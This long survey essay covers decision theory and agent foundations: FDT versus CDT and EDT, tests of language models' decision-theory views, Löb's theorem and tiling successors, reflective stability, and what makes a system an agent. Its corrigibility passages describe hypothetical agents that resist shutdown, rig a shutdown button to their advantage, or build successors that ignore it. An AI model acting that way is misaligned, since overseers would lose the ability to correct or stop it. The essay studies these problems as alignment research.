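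The two sides therefore agree on most of the arithmetic but disagree about what they are evaluating. FDT does well when judged by the average result over all the agent's possible situations, which is the natural measure for an engineer choosing a policy for an agent that others will predict. That average seems irrelevant to what someone looking at a bomb should do. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between acts, agents and decision procedures without saying which they mean. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider debate about Newcomb's problem, saying that many theorists have declared a winner without specifying how to measure performance. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the argument over FDT as an impasse between intuitions and proposes treating the theory as an account of commitment.

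Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how well they do in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand, and not on how it reaches its decision. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in every such problem. This definition excludes a problem in which a mind reader pays people for following CDT. But Schwarz argues that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair as well, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness has no formal definition yet. One difficulty is that a game could punish anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. The outcome would depend only on behaviour, but that agent could never win.

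MacAskill has two further objections that don't rely on intuitions about bombs. One is that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor can do better than chance by asking where the agent comes from. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski suggested accepting this result, but MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

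His other objection is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if its meaning is reversed, the calculator computes the same sums as ours. The outputs an FDT agent regards as tied to its own choice would then depend on how someone interprets the symbols. This is a serious difficulty for the theory because it affects even the standard version of Newcomb's problem.

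### Taking money from causal decision theorists

The case for FDT rests partly on the failures of rival theories. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem misses out on a million dollars but never loses money it already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that does cost the agent money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

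Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. An EDT agent declines. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in place, and that at least one box must have some, because the seller can't have predicted that he would take both. The two boxes' probabilities of being full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box is full with a probability of at least 1/2. Buying that box seems to gain him at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average, so he buys it, and once he has paid, he expects it to be empty.

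A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent can't commit on Monday to decline on Tuesday, and he foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

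Causal theorists can answer that the seller can't predict a buyer who tosses a coin. But she doesn't need much accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, a CDT agent still buys, and she earns about 5 cents on average. She could also empty the boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin, in which case CDT itself would favour choosing without a coin. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code she has, she can predict it perfectly, so Schwarz's remark that Newcomb's problem practically never comes up in a world like ours is less reassuring for software than for people.

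Some causal theorists would accept only choices that still look best once the agent knows it will make them, but no choice here meets that condition. A buyer who knows he will take the first box prefers the second, and one who knows he will decline expects money in both. Others might defend the inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday by comparing it to Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours committing to one box before the predictor examines the agent and taking both boxes afterwards. There, the examination ends the agent's influence over the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

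A more promising repair uses sets of probabilities, as infra-Bayesianism does. If the buyer considers one distribution in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second probably is, and judges each purchase by the less favourable distribution, he declines both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as one way to keep the core of CDT, though it changes how the agent forms its beliefs. They regard the offer as a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory. Schwarz, writing before their paper, said he knew of no case in which CDT gives a bad answer when properly spelled out. He would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others or is too proud to pay blackmailers than change the theory to get the same behaviour.

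### Tests on language models

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors introduced DTBench, a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models. It includes 130 questions about attitudes. The scoring records whether an answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither, and has no separate category for FDT.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Some questions test reasoning ability instead of attitudes. One asks whether someone about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should buy and wear a sleep mask, which would serve the same purpose as the EDT agent's blindfold.

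*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a short research note on the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6, reports the most recent results. Two models tested for comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory (FDT) in 100 out of 100 answers. This agreement is striking because experts are so divided, but it is evidence of what the models endorse in discussion, not of how they would act with something at stake.

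The note's main experiment tested whether training can change these views. Kimi played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player scored 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. The training grouped attempts in sets of 16 and reinforced those that scored above their group's average. If half of a group cooperates, a cooperator scores about −0.07 on average against the other 15, and a defector scores about 1.07. The training therefore favours defection, even though each member would score 1 if the whole group cooperated and 0 if it all defected.

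After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games so similar to this setting, and they have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents.

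## Trusting a successor: proof, self-reference and stability

Kimi moved towards CDT through outside training, but a more capable agent might rewrite its own decision rule or build another agent to continue its work. It would need some reason to expect good results. Suppose the delivery robot can install a better route planner. If the robot could work out every route the planner would choose, it could check them one by one, but then it wouldn't need the planner. It has to judge the planner by how the planner reasons, without knowing which routes it will choose. MIRI's 2014 agenda called this problem Vingean reflection.

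*Vingean reflection*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, gives a small-scale example. A chess player can't predict exactly what it will think in the next minute, but it wouldn't spend that minute thinking if it expected its thoughts to aim at losing. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concerns agents that might improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. The risk is greater for an agent that changes itself many times, because each change could corrupt its goals. If each of a million changes has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Mathematical proof is an obvious way to seek the necessary confidence in each change.

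### Löb's theorem

Suppose the robot takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe, where "safe" has some precise meaning. T includes ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to express statements about T's own proofs. The new planner would follow the same rule with T, but would search faster and find proofs that the robot misses.

To approve the planner, the robot has to prove that everything the planner does will be safe. It can easily prove that the planner takes only actions that T proves safe. To get from there to actual safety, it needs one more step, for every action b:

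if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

This looks harmless, since the robot relies on T already. But it runs into the theorem behind the five-and-ten problem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

So if T could prove the robot's missing step for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including driving into the river. When φ is "1 = 2", the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

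The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ", and assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so T also proves that T proves L.
2. Together, L and "T proves L" imply φ, so T proves φ.
3. The first two steps are themselves simple enough to carry out in T. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
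4. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then φ". That sentence is L, so T proves L.
5. By the first two steps, T proves φ.

Replacing proof with knowledge or belief doesn't necessarily help. The argument uses only three properties of "T proves", and standard logics of knowledge and belief give the same three to "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics, and so are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

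The theorem can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. The paper uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies of this program cooperate with each other.

### Approving a chain of successors

The robot can still approve the planner's actions one at a time, for example by checking the planner's proof that a particular route is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that general permission is harder because the first agent must endorse every judgement the second might make. One way to avoid this is to use the second agent only to find proofs, without letting it act. Another is to restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Both limit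 what the robot gains from the upgrade.

Alternatively, the robot could use a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the added assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A robot that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. The first robot has to start with T₃ to allow for three generations of successors.

| Generation | Proof system | Successors it can approve in this way |
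|---|---|---|
| first | T₃ = T₂ + "whatever T₂ proves is true" | those that use T₂ |
| second | T₂ = T₁ + "whatever T₁ proves is true" | those that use T₁ |
| third | T₁ = T₀ + "whatever T₀ proves is true" | those that use T₀ |
| fourth | T₀ | none that use T₀ or anything stronger |

Each generation can prove less than the last, though it may be faster and better informed. For example, the fourth generation can't prove that T₀ is consistent, although the third can. Starting with T₁₀₀ would make the chain longer, but it would still end.

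*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) looks for agents that can approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One of its remedies, "Marcello's waterfall", replaces the finite chain with an endless sequence of proof systems, each of which can justify trust in the next. The systems avoid contradiction because this trust depends on a condition they can prove for each system separately, but not for all at once.

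*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* traces a serious flaw in the waterfall directly to the agent's trust in itself. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel, and any day will do. It can prove that tomorrow's robot will make sure the parcel arrives, so it concludes that waiting meets the goal. The robot reasons the same way every day, so the parcel never arrives. This is called the procrastination paradox.

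A second remedy, parametric polymorphism, avoids the paradox by adding a number κ (kappa) to the proof system without specifying its value. The robot now has to prove that no parcel will be lost in the next κ days. If a successor has such a proof, the robot may conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1 days. But the robot can check today's actions itself, which brings the total back to κ days, so every generation can use the same system. Procrastination fails because a proof about κ has to hold for every value of κ, including 0, and a robot that waits until tomorrow can't prove that the parcel will arrive within 0 days. The drawback is that the robot's guarantee no longer covers all time, only κ days, and the robot doesn't know how many days that is.

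*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and that this condition holds for causal graphs with a particular structure.

Another option is to give up certainty. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would tile. Such an agent still can't know its own probabilities exactly, because self-referring sentences would then lead to contradictions. Paul Christiano and three co-authors showed that same year that a reasoner can consistently know its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but no computer could run their system. Logical inductors are computable and come to trust their future beliefs in a similar way, but that trust is guaranteed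 only in the long run.

### Reflective stability

Even if an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does, it may prefer one that reasons differently. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own way of reasoning or deciding.

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine its program on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. If the predictor is 99% accurate, rewriting itself on Monday to take only box B raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The rewrite comes before the examination, so it affects what the predictor puts in box B. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite at any price below $979,000.

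The new program wouldn't necessarily follow FDT. If another predictor had already examined the agent on Sunday, nothing it did on Monday could change her prediction, so the agent would design a successor that still takes both of her boxes.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats stability as a condition of rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) could reply that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. For example, someone who expects to be blackmailed might sensibly take a pill that makes them too stubborn to pay, but this doesn't show that stubbornness is wise. This is a reasonable defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help an engineer who has carefully checked how a CDT machine behaves, because the machine may stop using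 CDT.

EDT isn't stable either. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. After seeing heads, both CDT and EDT agents refuse, because paying would only lose them $10. Both would therefore want to rewrite themselves before the toss so that they would pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays without rewriting itself, because it acts on the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

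No agent can be stable in every environment. For example, a mind reader who pays agents for following CDT gives an FDT agent a reason to switch to CDT. Stability results therefore have to assume that the environment doesn't reward or punish self-modification itself.

### Trust without proof

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) recast tiling as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In *Understanding Trust*, one agent trusts another if, given the chance to make any of a particular set of modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be the same machine at different times, or a person and an AI system, with either one trusting the other. The same theory could therefore apply to people deciding whether to rely on a machine.

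Demski and colleagues study two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. One can easily prove that UDT 1.1 has no reason to modify itself, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward effects as some policy that doesn't. But this result hardly involves trust, since all the decisions come from one calculation. UDT 1.1 is also unrealistic, because a powerful agent couldn't decide in advance what to do in every possible situation.

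UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is more realistic, but its choices can be badly coordinated with each other. Suppose an agent chooses twice between pressing a red button and a green one. After the first choice, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second try. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it does better on average by pressing red. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

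The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if certain assumptions rule out such problems. Suppose the robot could solder its circuits so that it has to take the bridge on Friday. The argument compares expected utilities:

EU(solder)
= EU(pretend to solder now, and take the bridge on Friday)
≤ EU(the best pair of actions for now and Friday)
≤ EU(the best action now, and whatever the robot's rule picks on Friday)
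= EU(the best action now without soldering)

The first line is the fairness assumption that soldering is worth no more than pretending to solder and then taking the bridge. The last line holds because the robot knows it will still be following its rule on Friday. It doesn't need to know which route the rule will pick, so it can trust a choice it can't predict. The theorem covers only modifications that fix a single later choice and don't cause further modifications. It also allows for ties, so a robot that is indifferent might still solder.

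The third line is the weakest part. The robot has to value its unknown Friday choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a personal website, finds that errors in this valuation don't grow. If the robot undervalues its future choice by at most $3, soldering can look better than the alternatives by at most $3. The robot could still choose harmful modifications unless the error shrinks.

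Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that uses its later thinking whenever that benefits it. A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates this. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

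It isn't clear how to extend this from coin tosses to calculations. One obstacle is that UDT requires probabilities for everything the agent might observe. When an agent learns by thinking, an observation is in effect a complete list of its current beliefs, and a sentence stating that list is longer than any sentence to which the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Demski and colleagues describe a possible repair by Sam Eisenstat, but the result for such agents is still a conjecture.

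### Accepting shutdown

When an AI system has to trust people, the problem becomes corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work, because the agent may resist if the reward is too low and provoke a press if it is too high. The paper examined "utility indifference", which adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects as much from being shut down as from carrying on. The agent then shuts down on command, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. But it won't sacrifice anything to keep its successors obedient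 either, so it would build machinery that ignores the button if doing so served its normal goal even slightly better. It can also exploit the adjusted reward. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but building a small arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only after heads, and the reward for a press is adjusted to match. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements, which Nayebi (2026) still uses to define corrigibility.

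### Successors of trained systems

A common objection to this research is that trained neural networks don't approve successors by proof. A network that helped to develop its replacement would more likely rely on tests and past performance, much as people trust a calculator without proving that it works. The objection is strong against the work of 2013 and 2014, because the descending chain, the waterfall and κ all arise from requiring proof, and an agent that doesn't require it can avoid them. Researchers largely accepted this point when they moved to probabilities, although an agent that exactly maximises expected utility is still very different from a trained network.

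Tests don't solve the underlying problem either, because people want a more capable successor partly for situations they can't foresee and therefore can't test. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. CDT's instability doesn't depend on proof, since any system that reasons causally and can change its own dispositions has the same incentive to rewrite itself before a predictor examines it.

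Proof may still have a narrower use. A program could accept a change to its own code only if the change comes with a proof of some specific property, checked by a component that the program can't alter. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because the checker never has to prove its own soundness. However, it works only for properties that someone can state formally, and nobody knows how to state "shares our goals" that way.

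Demski and colleagues admit that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice. Demski's page at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. The aim is to work out when the first should trust the second. If the work succeeds, MATS expects it to produce advice for engineers, including those who build language models. In a more speculative project, Demski tries to guess what that advice would be and use it to suggest machine-learning research in the meantime.

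## What makes a system an agent

Theorems about trust start with an agent whose goals and beliefs are already specified. An engineer inspecting a trained neural network sees only numbers, and must first work out whether the network has goals or beliefs at all. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently capable system must have both, because a system with inconsistent preferences would waste its resources and a system with no model of the world would fail at long tasks.

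### The coherence argument

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument about preferences in order to attack it:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

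A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion is that the system chooses as if it had a utility function, whether or not it contains one. Writers on AI risk often go on to argue that such systems would seek power.

The usual argument for the first premise is the money pump. Suppose the delivery robot prefers battery A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to a battery it prefers. It starts with A. It gives a dealer A and $1 for C, then C and $1 for B, then B and $1 for A. The robot now has the battery it started with and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

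A robot that foresaw this might refuse the first swap. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* shows that a short sequence of offers can make even agents that look ahead lose money. The dealer announces three offers in advance, and the sale ends as soon as the robot accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for $1, the second is to swap A for B at no charge, and the third is to swap A for C at no charge. If the robot refuses all three, it keeps A for nothing. The robot reasons backwards. It would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $1, so the robot pays the dollar (assuming it prefers A to B by more than that).

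The theorem people cite most often on this question is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries match a ranking by expected utility if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both. |
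| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z). |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse. |

The robot with three batteries violates transitivity, while an infra-Bayesian agent violates independence. In Ellsberg's example, the agent values a bet on black from the unknown urn at $40, so it prefers a guaranteed $41 to that bet. But it prefers a coin toss between bets on red and black, which it values at $50, to a coin toss between a bet on red and $41, which it values at only $40.50.

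### Preferences with gaps

The theorem doesn't mention exploitation, and Thornley argues that no other theorem connects the axioms to it. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments for the separate axioms, such as those in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. These depend on further assumptions about how agents behave, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so the case depends heavily on it.

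Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent that faces two options has to pick one, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

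An agent with gaps in its preferences can make trades that leave it worse off, but its preferences never force it to. If it has the egg and a dollar, it might swap both for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under that policy, it keeps the album after the first swap.

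This policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. An agent that had given up A would be stuck if it then had to choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse still, because the policy rules out both. But an agent that met these conditions would have seen that giving up A could lead only to something worse, and it would have kept A. An agent that didn't know the offers in advance might lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

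In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. Wentworth had earlier argued that such agents were stable, but Nate Soares changed his mind. The reply treats such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, using the example of two friends sharing a pizza.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
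|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They refuse every time, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both gave up these vetoes, they would have anchovy on half the evenings and pepperoni on the rest, so David would average 2.5 and John 2. When one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can draw lots over who gives up a veto, with odds that leave how often they have anchovy unchanged. Once they have a contract to give up vetoes in this way, the pair behaves like a single agent with complete preferences.

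In his response to the post, Thornley points out that this argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Under his own policy, the pair could swap mushroom for anchovy, and later anchovy for pepperoni, without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and note that the contract may fail if the two members expect different offers.

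Thornley is right that nobody has proved the first premise in its usual form. Advanced systems may still lack preferential gaps, because training might remove them for reasons unrelated to money pumps. The question matters for corrigibility because Thornley has proposed building agents with incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have an incentive to undo the design.

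### What competence requires an agent to know

An agent can have complete and consistent preferences and still hold false beliefs. One can assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a program that acts at random. A proof that capable agents must know something about their surroundings therefore has to start from what they achieve. It seems that a process that succeeds in many different worlds would have to build a model of the one it is in. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair lists proving this as an open problem.

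In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

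Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out how the environment behaves. Suppose the bridge is open on a random 70% of nights, and we want to learn this from the robot's choices alone. We give the robot a goal it can meet either by turning left first and then finding the bridge open on at most k of its next ten visits, or by turning right first and then finding it open on more than k. If k is 6, turning right has a 65% chance of success, so an optimal robot turns right. If k is 7, turning left has a 62% chance, so it turns left. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 70%. More visits would give a finer estimate.

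The general guarantee, for a transition with probability P, is

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

Goal length matters more than reliability here. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still encodes an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may encode almost nothing about it. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

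They also tested the method on an agent that violated their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tried. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the goals got deeper, at about the rate in the formula.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin between left and right succeeds half the time whatever the bridge does, and its choices reveal nothing about the bridge. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

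In an earlier theorem, from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning that it has information about what affects what. In the robot example, seeing the warning light on raised the chance of closure from 30% to 63%, but the figures could be the same if the light controlled the bridge. Now suppose someone jams the light on and tells the robot. If the light only reports closures, the chance of closure is back at 30% and the robot should try the bridge, but if the light controls the bridge, the chance is 63% and the robot should go the long way. A robot that chooses correctly in both kinds of world must have information about which one it is in. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals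 in a familiar one.

These theorems are limited evidence about an agent's beliefs, because they show that its behaviour contains the information in a world model but not that it consults a model when it plans. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also meet the theorems' conditions. Whether such a table counts as a world model is partly a matter of definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term ambiguous even among people who build such systems, since some of them count any policy as an implicit model. The method also requires knowing the agent's goals. Other methods can infer goals from behaviour, but they require knowing how the environment works. Someone who knows neither the goals nor the environment can't work out both from behaviour alone.

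### Selection theorems and natural abstractions

Wentworth calls results of this type selection theorems. A selection theorem starts from a process, such as evolution, training or market competition, that favours systems that do well in some range of environments, and shows what structure the selected systems must have. The world-model theorems fit this description well, and the coherence argument would be a selection theorem if its first premise were a theorem.

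Such results are easy to overstate. According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, a good controller acts deterministically, although it is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. The controller could do the same thing in every state and still count as a "model".

The world-model theorems take the list of states as given. Nobody has such a list for a real machine, which might divide the world up quite differently from the way people do. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, this is less likely than it seems. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that matters on the other side of the room. Wentworth thinks most of the world can be summarized this way, and that a wide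 range of minds will therefore settle on roughly the same summaries. If so, a machine's model would contain something close to our concept of a parcel, and an engineer could look for it.

Suppose two observers study a long series of tosses of a biased coin. Each can estimate the bias from any large part of the series, and once they know the bias, seeing some tosses doesn't help them predict the others. Wentworth and Lorell have proved that if two observers make the same predictions and each has a summary that, like the bias, has both of these properties, the two summaries carry nearly the same information.

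The experimental evidence is mixed. Chris Olah and colleagues found similar detectors for edges and curves in several image classifiers that different groups had trained. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to photographs that caused an existing classifier to label a dog as a cat, though people still saw a dog. They then trained a new classifier only on altered pictures with these apparently wrong labels, and it recognised ordinary, correctly labelled pictures far better than chance. The changes therefore contained real patterns that help to tell cats from dogs but that people don't notice. Networks may learn the same patterns as each other without learning the concepts that people use. The hypothesis is also less secure for the concepts that matter most in alignment, because "what people value" may not have a summary as compact as temperature.

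### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may block a pipe completely, but it doesn't fit this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit does fit, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become poorer.

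The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, the mouse starts going left. The mouse also changes direction if she makes the ice so slippery that it usually slips the wrong way.

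Further experiments identify what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes. Real systems will often respond suboptimally, and making all the necessary changes to a large system takes a lot of work.

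*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but criticises it for depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. The algorithm finds an agent if the diagram includes separate variables for the rules behind the mouse's choice, the ice and the cheese, but finds none if the diagram omits them, even though both versions describe essentially the same situation. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal.

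### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

These definitions often classify the same real system differently. The table applies three of them to a thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves, and a language model with tools and a task.

| System | Do its choices fit a utility function? | Does its behaviour reveal a world model? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? |
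|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | yes, trivially | no | not by itself |
| chess program | roughly, within the game | the theorem doesn't apply | yes, if it gets the new rules |
| language model with tools | only in part | as far as it succeeds at long, varied tasks | often, if someone tells it |

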